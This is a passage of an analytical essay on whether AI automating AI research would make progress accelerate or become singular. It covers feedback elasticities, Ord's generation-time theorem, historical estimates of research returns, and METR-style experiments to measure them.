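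The result may also depend on which capabilities we consider. The loop requires only the abilities that help AI find better algorithms. Those abilities might improve at an accelerating rate while others that matter to the rest of the economy lag behind, for example because the data needed to learn them are scarce. An explosion in algorithmic efficiency could therefore look modest for a time from outside the industry.

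### Loops through revenue and chips

All these conditions hold the supply of chips fixed. If revenue from better AI pays for more chips, growth in the chip supply becomes part of the feedback loop.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two routes by which extra revenue can improve a single company's models. The company can buy more chips for training, which makes the next model more capable even if the algorithms don't change. It can also buy chips for experiments and for running AI systems that do research, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Each route adds a term to the total.

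Suppose that the software loop alone contributes 0.7, so that it would fade. Suppose also that each doubling of capability, measured in effective compute, raises revenue by 15%, an elasticity of 0.2, and that spending on chips rises in proportion to revenue. The training route then adds 0.2. If the elasticity of discoveries with respect to research chips is 0.5 and β is also 0.5, the research route adds 0.2 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.2. The total is 1.1, so growth accelerates even though the software loop is well below one. In this example, growth would accelerate as long as each doubling raised revenue by more than 11%.

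The training route could produce accelerating growth even if algorithmic research stopped, provided revenue responded strongly enough to capability. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives the equivalent condition for a whole economy, where growth is explosive if every dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. For individual companies, chip purchases currently depend less closely on revenue because outside investors supply much of the money. These investors may pay for chips long before the revenue arrives, or stop paying when it disappoints.

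*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats the economy as a network in which research in one field also makes research in others more productive. Suppose there are two fields, software and chip design, and in each the elasticity of new discoveries is 0.8 with respect to the field's own progress and 0.3 with respect to the other's. Either field would slow down if the other stood still, but if both advance together, the elasticities add up to 1.1 and both accelerate. With more fields and unequal links, the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities replaces this sum, and the threshold is still one.

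Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automate all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The date depends heavily on the calibration, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The more useful result is that the model needs so little automation outside software. Growth can still become infinite if some tasks are hard to automate, provided that AI takes over the others fast enough. But Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will matter.

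Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for software, 65% for improving chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements, but they suggest that an r slightly below one would be a weak reason to expect overall AI progress to fade.

The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest. A developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build. The sum of the elasticities doesn't reflect this difference. A total of 1.1 implies acceleration whether it comes mostly from software or mostly from chip factories, but in the second case the acceleration could take decades to become obvious.

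## How the time each generation takes changes the outcome

Jones's equation contains no delay, so research speeds up the instant efficiency rises. In practice, an improvement has to go through experiments, a training run and deployment before it helps anyone find the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. He argues that it largely determines whether growth can be singular, which means reaching infinity at a finite date in the model. He doubts anyone in the field expects a real AI system to do that, but a singular model could still fit the period before that date better than an exponential one.

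### Continuous growth and growth in steps

In the continuous equation, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5 as before, each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into about seven and a half years. Any exponent above one makes efficiency reach infinity in a finite time, so all super-exponential growth in this family of equations is singular.

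Other continuous equations behave differently. If dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

and growth is singular only if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A log A it is infinite. Efficiency then grows doubly exponentially, with an exponent that itself grows exponentially, but it stays finite at every date. Ord regards this as a narrow exception, because a little duplicated effort or a slight increase in the difficulty of research would be enough to remove it.

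If each generation takes a fixed amount of time, growth can never be singular, meaning that it can't reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. The continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If improvements arrive only at the end of each unit, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. These jumps are enormous, but A is still finite after any finite number of steps.

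This also applies when the elasticity, ε, is above one. With ε at 1.2, a tenfold first increase and six months per generation, the doubling time of effective compute falls from 1.8 months in the first generation to about 11 days in the tenth. It keeps falling towards zero, but effective compute never reaches infinity. Ord therefore warns against using the doubling time to test for singular growth.

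AI companies improve their systems all the time rather than in separate steps, but Ord finds the same result in a continuous equation where today's progress depends on the capability of some fixed time ago. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies a delayed equation of this kind and derives a speed limit from it. The limit depends on R, the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder. If R is above one, a small lead in capability, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplies by at most R per delay, however fast the research runs. With R at 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the lead can grow by at most 44% a year. Halving the delay would raise that limit to 107%, while extra researchers or chips that left R and the delay unchanged would not raise it.

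### Ord's theorem

Generations need not all take the same time. If T₁ is the length of the first generation, T₂ the length of the second and so on, Ord's theorem states that growth is singular if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total, and
- capability grows without bound as the generations continue.

He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability stays finite. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many generations can't take it to infinity. If both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level before the total generation time has elapsed.

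On a graph of capability against time, each generation is a stair whose width is the time it takes and whose height is the capability it adds. Capability can grow without bound by a finite date only if the widths shrink to zero. The heights don't have to increase. They can stay constant, or even shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on, because the sum of that series also grows without bound.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years. These times shrink to zero, but so slowly that their total is infinite. Growth is then never singular, even if capability rises faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and growth is singular even when the improvements are small and shrinking.

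### Solomonoff's example with a minimum generation time

Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and reasoned that it would halve every two once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. His equations reached infinity after 4.6, 11 or 21.5 years, depending on how much people spent on the machines. He added that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down.

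In Ord's simpler version, AI takes over the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

If no generation can be shorter than some minimum, the doublings speed up as before until generations reach that minimum, then continue at a steady pace.

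| Minimum generation time | Computer speed after four years | Growth per year from then on |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | none, as the model has ended |
| One week | 256 times the start | about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times |
| One month | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| Six months | 16 times | 4 times |

Any minimum time per generation removes the singularity, but the length of that minimum greatly affects how fast progress is. A one-week minimum would still produce growth that no physical system could sustain for long, while a six-month minimum would make progress no faster than some current estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency. For forecasting AI progress, it is therefore more useful to know the shortest achievable generation time than whether growth is singular in principle.

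### What sets the generation time now

A leading training run took about three months in early 2025, while frontier models came one to two years apart, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Much of the remaining time goes on preparation. Before the final run, companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release, according to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). After training, developers have to evaluate the model and build it into their research tools. The stages overlap, since researchers can keep looking for better methods while a model trains. Burtsev assumes that an improvement in capability takes half a year to affect research, which is a plausible guess.

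Some loops are much faster. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ord doubts that this could improve the agent much without changes to the model itself. At the other extreme, developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades.

Training runs have actually been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020 the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year. It also calculates a limit beyond which longer runs stop being worthwhile, using a rule from Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*. A developer with a deadline can start now with today's methods and chips, or wait for better ones and train for less time. If progress multiplies the value of each day's training by e^g a year, a run of length L that ends at the deadline achieves an amount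 proportional to L · e^(−gL), which is largest when

L = 1/g

If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips improve 1.35-fold, g is about 1.4 and the longest worthwhile training run is 8.6 months. That limit would fall to 4.6 months if algorithms improved tenfold a year, and to 2.4 months if they improved a hundredfold. Faster progress therefore gives developers a reason to shorten training, because a model that takes too long to train will be out of date when it is finished.

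### Shorter runs or larger ones

Better algorithms also make shorter training runs possible. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, give an example in which training becomes thirty times more efficient, and a developer uses a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Eth and Davidson argue that if each run were somewhat shorter than the last, training times could eventually approach zero, so the need to train new models would delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

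A developer that uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner can't use the same gain to make the model better. Suppose that training takes up all of a six-month generation, ε is 1.2 and the current system has ten times the effective compute of its predecessor. The next training methods are then 15.8 times as efficient. The developer could use all of this gain to train a model with 15.8 times the effective compute, which would take another six months. Or it could accept a tenfold increase and use the remaining factor of 1.58 to finish 37% sooner.

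If the developer always takes the second option, each generation brings a tenfold increase, and successive generations take 6, 3.8, 2.4 and 1.5 months, and so on. All of them together take about 16 months, so growth is singular even though the improvements never get larger. If the developer always takes the first option, the improvements keep getting larger but growth is never singular.

Only a limited share of each gain can go towards speed. If ε is 1.2 and more than a sixth of each gain (in orders of magnitude) goes towards shortening training, each increase in effective compute is smaller than the last, and their total is finite. The thirtyfold example uses about a third of the gain for speed, which a loop could sustain only if ε were at least 1.48. The calculation also assumes that AI researchers find as much in a short generation as in a long one, which would be difficult if experiments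 didn't speed up too.

Davidson's central guess in a separate analysis of retraining is that, once AI has automated AI research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a much more explosive scenario, where one doubling would have been enough, two are needed and acceleration takes twice as long.

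His simulations give longer delays than the simple calculation because the calculation assumes that companies will already have shortened their training runs by the time AI takes over the research. In one simulation, software progress reaches infinity after five months if improvements take effect immediately, after ten months if the first system took 30 days to train, and after 16 months if it took 100 days. Progress still reaches infinity because the simulations treat retraining as continuous, with no minimum length. Ord expects training time to stop falling at some point, which would end the period of singular growth early.

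### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks a path with four phases is quite plausible:

1. Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially at today's pace.
2. AI does more and more of it. The generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches an upper limit and levels off.

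If every generation were three times as efficient as the last, cutting the generation time from a year to three months would raise annual growth from threefold to 81-fold. Growth would accelerate only while the generation time was getting shorter.

The steady third phase depends on Ord's assumption that each generation improves capability by the same factor, which corresponds to an ε of exactly one. If ε stayed above one, growth would keep accelerating after the generation time reached its minimum, though it could not become singular. If ε were below one, growth would start to slow even without an upper limit nearby.

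Any of these phases could matter a great deal without being singular. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### How the choice of measure affects the result

Whether growth counts as super-exponential also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is logarithmic, so a program's odds against a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially.

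AI capability scores can have the same problem. With ε at 1.2 and generations of equal length, effective compute grows super-exponentially, but a score equal to its logarithm grows only exponentially. Each step in the score is 20% larger than the last, and the logarithm of the score is nearly a straight line. Anyone using a logarithmic score should therefore check whether its steps are getting larger, because the score can grow more slowly than an exponential even when ε is above one.

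The threshold for singular growth does not change under this change of scale, because a quantity grows without bound by a certain date if and only if its logarithm does. Ord calls two measures similar when neither can grow without bound unless the other does, so if growth is singular in one, it is singular in the other.

Some popular measures are not similar in this sense. As a system's accuracy approaches 100%, its average time between failures goes to infinity, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. Effective compute may not be similar to general ability either. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and even unlimited effective compute might not make current methods work well on other tasks.

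### Why past returns cannot settle the question

Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is finite at every date, although the usual continuous equation would imply a singularity.

Ord concludes that returns observed over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless we already know the form of the equation. Both conditions in his theorem concern the whole sequence of generations, so later generations can outweigh those observed so far. He still counts an elasticity above one as some evidence for an explosion and one below that as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

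Near the threshold, even very long observation would not help much in predicting the outcome. Generation times of 1/n and 1/n^1.01 years lead to opposite outcomes, yet after a thousand generations the two times differ by only 7%. Companies could at least measure how long their own generations take, and Ord suggests requiring the leading ones to report it, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

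## Estimates from the history of software research

Past returns can't show how the loop would end, but they are evidence about whether it would speed up at first, and most published values of r come from them. The calculation needs only two growth rates, because Jones's equation implies that when both are steady

r = g_A / g_L

where g_A is the growth rate of efficiency and g_L is the growth rate of research effort.

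In image recognition, the compute needed to train a network to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of people publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months. Over the ten years, efficiency doubled 13.3 times and the number of researchers doubled 9.2 times, so r is about 1.45.

### Estimates by field

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. For four fields, they took the pace of progress from earlier studies and measured effort by counting authors in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

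| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Ratio of growth rates | Estimate of r (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

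SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under fixed constraints. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs, not how much compute.

Each row is based on a single observation, the average pace of progress over the whole period. Erdil and colleagues therefore started from very loose assumptions, which gave r a 90% chance of being between 0.03 and 37, and used the observation to narrow that range. The resulting chance that r is above one is better than 75% for image recognition but only a little better than even for linear programming. Both figures assume that Jones's equation is right and that the number of authors is a fair measure of effort, and one data point can't test either assumption.

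The estimate of r depends heavily on which authors are counted. For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues counted people whose papers dealt with both computer vision and deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Hardly anyone fitted that description in 2012, so the count grew several hundredfold in ten years. Computer vision as a whole started from a larger base and probably grew more slowly. If so, a broader count would give a higher r.

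The best data come from computer chess. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has 255 published measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024, and its developers record how many tests of proposed changes they run each day. The estimate of r from these data is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could still be 1.

Dividing Stockfish's 55% annual efficiency growth by the 23% annual growth in testing gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. This ratio equals r only when progress is on a steady path. A team that never grew but kept making discoveries would have an infinite ratio, whatever its true returns. In the fitted chess model, 23% more testing each year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%, so Stockfish was improving faster than its testing effort could support for long. Part of the excess came from a single jump in 2020,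 when the program began using a small neural network to evaluate chess positions. Language models may be in a similar situation, since their short history includes a few very large improvements.

Even a long record may not help much. Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.25 for the whole US economy from 66 years of data on productivity and the number of researchers. But the two series rose so closely together that, for separating λ from β, the 66 observations provide only about as much information as three would. At the usual significance level, the data were even consistent with the number of researchers having no effect on productivity.

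### Gains that efficiency figures miss

Writing for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used these estimates to judge whether software progress would accelerate after AI had automated AI research. They give most weight to image recognition, because SAT solvers, linear programming and most of the chess work have little to do with modern AI. They also address the objection that training efficiency is the wrong measure, since the number of AI systems doing research depends on how efficiently models run. In OpenAI's study of image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15 months.

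Eth and Davidson then make two upward adjustments. Post-training improvements multiply the gains from pretraining, and Anthropic has informally estimated that they are equivalent to about tripling compute each year, roughly the same as the gain from better pretraining algorithms. If so, the true g_A is about twice the measured one, and r could double. This assumes that the measured growth in effort produced both kinds of progress, which is doubtful if post-training needed a new group of researchers.

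Some improvements let AI systems do things that older systems couldn't do with any amount of compute. Measuring the compute needed to reach an old standard misses these gains, so Eth and Davidson also count a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to the AIs' output as running twice as many copies would. They think this could plausibly double r again.

Together these adjustments give a range of about 1 to 4. Holding hardware constant lowers it to about 0.5 to 2, which is centred on the threshold of 1 on a logarithmic scale. The capability adjustment also changes what r measures, because it adds the effect of better algorithms on AI's usefulness as a researcher. The three-term condition of Cunningham and colleagues includes that effect in the other two terms, so including it in r as well would count it twice.

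Davidson has separately set out his own adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| Training runs stop getting larger | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as the easier improvements run out | 1.2 |

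The fifth row allows for improvements that researchers found only because each new generation of hardware let them work at a larger scale. Davidson estimates the size of this effect from image recognition, where efficiency doubled every nine months by Epoch AI's measure but every 16 months in OpenAI's study, which kept the performance target fixed.

He treats values from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible and puts about 58% probability on values above one. His conclusion depends heavily on the individual steps. For example, in the second row he assumes that each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of copies. Small machine learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. If the true figure were 1.5, the final estimate would be about 0.9.

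### From better algorithms to more research labour

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated how much more research labour a developer would get from the same chips if its algorithms improved. His estimate can be used to check the simple model's assumption that labour rises in proportion to efficiency (L = K · A).

He measures labour by how much faster the existing staff would have to work to achieve the same thing. Researchers who work twice as fast count double, but twice as many researchers count for only 2^0.7, or 1.6 times as much, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Suppose that running a model becomes c times cheaper and each copy runs v times faster. The chips can then support c/v times as many copies, so labour rises by a factor of

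(c/v)^0.7 · v = c^0.7 · v^0.3

Smaller networks are both cheaper and faster to run. Greenblatt assumes that if running a model becomes c times cheaper, its speed rises as the cube root of c, and research labour then rises as c^0.8. He also guesses that cutting running costs is somewhat easier than improving the best models, so the work needed to double training efficiency could instead make a model 2.4 times cheaper to run (2^1.25). Multiplying the exponents gives 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research labour.

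Greenblatt calls the exact match a coincidence. He raises the exponent slightly, to 1.1, because developers would spend some of their effort on speed and quality instead of cost. But he considers anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible in place of 1.25, and that range alone would put the result between 0.4 and 1.6. After Davidson argued that better-trained models would also do better research, Greenblatt raised his estimate to about two. An exponent of one is therefore reasonable if AI researchers become cheaper and faster but no better at research.

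### The missing input

Research also uses experimental compute, and AI companies have been buying chips even faster than they have been hiring. Suppose that research effort combines experimental compute, X, with labour, L:

effort = X^w · L^(1−w)

The weight w is the elasticity of effort with respect to experimental compute. Effort grows at the rate w · g_X + (1 − w) · g_L. If X grew faster than L, counting only researchers underestimates the growth in effort and therefore overestimates r.

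The result needs one more correction before it applies to the loop. When AI takes over the research and the supply of chips is fixed, L rises with algorithmic efficiency but X does not. Doubling efficiency then adds only 1 − w doublings of effort, so the number to compare with one is (1 − w) · r.

Greenblatt estimates that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year and compute fourfold, while the labour force doubled, which is equivalent to a 1.6-fold increase in speed. He sets w at 0.4, based partly on polling people about how much slower researchers would be with a tenth of the compute. He guesses they would be 2.5 times slower, and the base-10 logarithm of 2.5 is about 0.4.

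Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made a similar calculation for Epoch AI in 2025, using OpenAI's growth since late 2022. They put annual growth at threefold for efficiency, 3.7-fold for compute and 2.3-fold for staff. They set w at about two-thirds, their estimate of compute's share of research spending.

| | r counting labour only | r counting labour and compute | (1 − w) · r, with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
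| Greenblatt's figures | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Ho and Whitfill's figures | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

Counting only labour puts r above one in both cases. After both corrections, r is below one on both sets of figures. On Greenblatt's it is close to one, and it would be well above one if labour grew with the square of algorithmic efficiency. Without that assumption, r would reach one on Greenblatt's other figures if efficiency had grown about fourfold a year, which is well within the range of current estimates. On Ho and Whitfill's other figures, efficiency would need to have grown about 32-fold a year.

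More recent growth rates don't resolve the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute made up the rest, and staff grew 2.5-fold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold, effort grew about threefold a year. That gives an r of 1.0 if efficiency tripled each year and 2.1 if it grew tenfold. With experimental compute fixed, those values fall to 0.33 and 0.70. This calculation treats all research compute as experimental, although an unknown part of it runs AI systems that do research.

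### Thin data

Ho and Whitfill also object to the data. For language models, as for image recognition, there is no good year-by-year record of efficiency, only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Progress may well have sped up when companies began training models to reason.

Measures of research effort are no better. When Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers on language processing, their 90% range for r lay entirely above one. But this count leaves out ideas from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which pass signals around layers of a network and became popular in computer vision. Counting staff and chips at a single company leaves out academic research. Academic resources have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would raise r. Thin data are therefore a reason to widen the range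 in both directions. Leaving out experimental compute, by contrast, pushes estimates of r upwards.

The contributions of labour and compute are also hard to separate because they have risen together. If a company doubles both and gets better algorithms, it can't tell from that alone which one was responsible. The value of w has to come from another source, such as a poll or a spending share, and the choice matters a great deal. Raising w from 0.4 to two-thirds, with Greenblatt's growth rates unchanged, would cut his final figure from 0.90 to 0.39.

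### Which experiments matter

Forethought's main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training a model the size of GPT-3 (a large language model from 2020) took a tenth of the compute, the same chips could run ten times as many experiments of that size. The number of experiments would then keep growing even with a fixed supply of chips.

This is true, but it was also true in the past. If experiments become more numerous as efficiency improves, then researchers in earlier years also had more of them than the growth in chips suggests, and the same efficiency gains came from more effort. Applying the correction to both periods gives

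r = g_A / (w · (g_X + g_A) + (1 − w) · g_L)

and this exceeds one under exactly the same condition as (1 − w) · r did before. Ho and Whitfill's 0.32 rises to 0.58 and Greenblatt's 0.90 to 0.94, but the correction can never move an estimate across the threshold.

Davidson argues instead that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the training runs for the best models. Those runs have grown about as fast as the supply of chips, so companies can't run many more such experiments now than they could a few years ago. If so, the omitted input X hardly grew, and it would not grow in the loop either. With no growth in X, the factor 1 − w cancels and the condition becomes g_A > g_L, so the labour-only figures of 2.7 and 1.3 are the right ones.

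Much of the disagreement is therefore about what size of experiment researchers learn most from. If small, fixed-size experiments are enough, growth in compute has let researchers run many more of them, and the historical estimates of r are much too high. If only experiments near the largest scale are informative, the estimates need little correction for compute. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They offer this as a sign that AI researchers could manage with small experiments, but it also suggests that the extra compute of recent years was useful, which is evidence against a high r.

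They add that abundant AI labour could get more out of each experiment, for example by catching design errors beforehand or stopping a run as soon as the result is clear. This would make w smaller than it has been in the past. Nobody has a good estimate of how far labour can replace experiments, an objection discussed in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

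### Human research and AI research

All these estimates describe research by people, whereas ε concerns research by AI. To estimate ε from them, we have to assume that an increase in AI labour has the same effect as an equal increase in human labour, even when that increase is far larger than any in the data. Ho and Whitfill note that economists built Jones's equation for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

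Growing AI assistance also makes recent data harder to use. If AI tools make researchers more productive and the estimate counts only people, effort has grown faster than it appears. If this help raised the growth of OpenAI's effective workforce from 2.3-fold to threefold a year, the labour-only r would fall from 1.3 to 1.0. Estimates from before 2022 don't have this problem, but they mostly cover other kinds of software.

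The biggest gap in the historical data is researcher quality. The data show what happened when a field gained more people of roughly similar ability, but they include no case in which every researcher was replaced by one with ten times the effective compute. Nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as capable is worth two ordinary ones or fifty, and the elasticity ε depends directly on that comparison. Ho and Whitfill conclude that we would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of the same records. An experiment can give the same research problem to AI systems with different amounts of effective compute and measure how much each one improves algorithmic efficiency.

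## How optimisation experiments could measure the elasticity

Such an experiment needs a training problem with a clear score, for example the amount of compute it takes to bring a small language model down to a fixed level of prediction error. It then has four steps:

1. Choose several AI models with different amounts of effective compute.
2. Give each model the same starting algorithm and the same research budget, and ask it to make the training more efficient.
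3. Check the results independently, and record the efficiency each model reached as a multiple of the starting efficiency.
4. Plot the logarithm of that efficiency against the logarithm of the model's effective compute.

The slope estimates ε for that one problem and that one starting point.

In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar experiment. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Each model had eight chips, no internet access and a starting recipe that needed 3,290 steps. A model that cut the number to 3,010 would have reached 3,290/3,010, or 1.09 times the starting efficiency, if each step still took the same compute. That isn't guaranteed, because some optimisers do more arithmetic per step.

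The table in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's step count after 24 hours and its best step count. Only the 24-hour figures suit the plot, because the runs lasted from 0.6 to 8.7 days. The table doesn't give each model's effective compute, which the plot needs for its horizontal axis.

### An invented example

Suppose that three models produce these results. The numbers are made up.

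| Effective compute | Efficiency reached | Slope from the model above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | – |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.12 |

The first two models have gains of 5% and 20%, the same as the earlier pair. Between the second and third models, the slope is log(1.60/1.20) / log 10. This is about twice the slope between the first two but still far below one, even though the gain grows twelvefold from the first model to the third, from 5% to 60%.

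### From one problem to the whole loop

A single problem is a small part of what a generation of AI could work on. Training also depends on the architecture, the data and much else, and the total elasticity depends heavily on how improvements to these parts combine. If each improvement saves a fixed proportion of the compute the others leave, the efficiencies multiply, so their logarithms add and so do the slopes. Ten such problems with a slope of 0.12 each would give a total slope of 1.2.

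The total is much lower if each problem concerns a separate part of the cost, as in the two-part example of Cunningham and colleagues. The overall slope is then an average of the separate slopes, weighted by each part's share of the cost, so ten problems with a slope of 0.12 each still give 0.12 overall. Real training probably lies in between. Researchers could find out where by combining the winning changes in one training run and measuring the joint saving. They would also have to divide the research budget between the problems, because a real developer can't spend the whole budget on every problem.

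A model may also contribute more after one round of research. If every model could repeat its original gain on the improved code, eight rounds would multiply the slopes by eight and bring the second slope to about 1. But agents usually find less in later rounds, so the experiment has to continue until each model has spent as much as a developer would in a whole generation.

Finally, the next generation inherits all the earlier improvements. Let G be the factor by which a generation improves the methods it starts with, over all problems and rounds. Then

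log Aₙ₊₁ = log Aₙ + log G

G rises with the model's effective compute and falls as the starting methods get better. With training compute fixed, the elasticity for the loop is

ε = 1 + m − h

In the sum 1 + m − h, the 1 is the inherited part, m is the slope from the experiment, totalled over problems and rounds, and h is the percentage by which G shrinks when the starting methods are 1% more efficient. The sum exceeds one whenever m is larger than h. In Jones's model, m equals s · r and h equals s, so the sum is the earlier formula, (1 − s) + s · r. A measured slope of 0.06 is therefore weak evidence against acceleration until somebody measures h too.

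To measure h, researchers could run the same model from several starting points. Suppose the middle model in the example achieves a 20% efficiency gain from the original code but only 15% from code that is already twice as efficient. Then h is log(1.20/1.15) / log 2, or about 0.06. If this problem were the whole of AI research, comparing the two weaker models would give an ε just below one, and comparing the two stronger models would give an ε of about 1.06. The answer depends on the difference between two small numbers, so both need precise measurement.

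Public contests are useful here because they keep every earlier version of the code. METR (2026) suggests starting agents from a chosen point in the speedrun's history and comparing their progress with what people achieved from the same point. Using several starting points would also give h.

### The expenditure horizon

The plot compares AI models with one another. In July 2026 METR proposed comparing them with people by measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement on an optimisation problem.

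Measuring the elasticity requires two curves of improvement against money spent, one for the AI agent and one for human researchers. Experimenters run the agent on the problem and record its best verified score as spending rises. For the human curve, they use interviews, past records or a company's budget to estimate what a further 1% improvement costs at the current state of the art. The agent is the better buy until the curves cross, after which people are.

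The method assumes that agents start faster than humans but run out of ideas sooner. METR saw this pattern in RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks, where agents beat human experts when both had two hours and lost when both had eight. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model explains why a developer can't get the same gain twice by rerunning a cheap, successful agent, because the first run has already made the easiest improvements.

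In another invented case, people need $2,000 for each 1% improvement. An agent achieves the first 1% for $500, and each fourfold increase in spending adds half a percentage point. The curves cross at about $3,400, where both give a 1.7% improvement. But a sensible developer would stop using the agent after about $720, because each further dollar would achieve more if spent on people. The agent's improvement up to that point would have cost about $2,260 in human labour, a saving of about $1,540. METR regards this saving as somewhat closer to the agent's economic value, but finds the horizon easier to explain and to estimate.

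The horizon is sensitive to the human cost. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1% gain, the horizon would fall by 60%, to about $1,360, although the gain at the crossing would fall only from 1.7% to 1.4%. METR found that such changes left its ranking of models roughly the same but not the dollar amounts. The human cost is also hard to estimate, because public records show only the ideas that worked, while the contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

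METR measures money instead of time because a developer has to decide whether to spend the next dollar on people or on AI. The cost has to include experiments, which made up 70–90% of the total for most of METR's runs. Counting only the cost of running the model would have made the agents look three to ten times cheaper. METR's human curve counts only wages because the contributors it interviewed had spent little on chips, but counting only wages wouldn't work for research at an AI company.

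Once agents stop falling behind at large budgets, the curves no longer cross, so the horizon is undefined. METR would then describe agents the way economists already describe human research, by the cost of each 1% improvement or by the elasticity of efficiency with respect to spending.

This last elasticity measures what a developer gets from buying more work from the same model, while ε depends on what a better model achieves. The agent curves contain information about both. Their heights at a single budget supply the points for the log-log plot. Comparing them at a single score shows how much more a developer would have to spend on a weak model to match a strong one. That gives the exchange rate between the number of researchers and their quality, which historical data can't provide. If the weaker model levels off below that score, extra copies of it may not be enough, however much the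 developer spends.

### Choosing the problem

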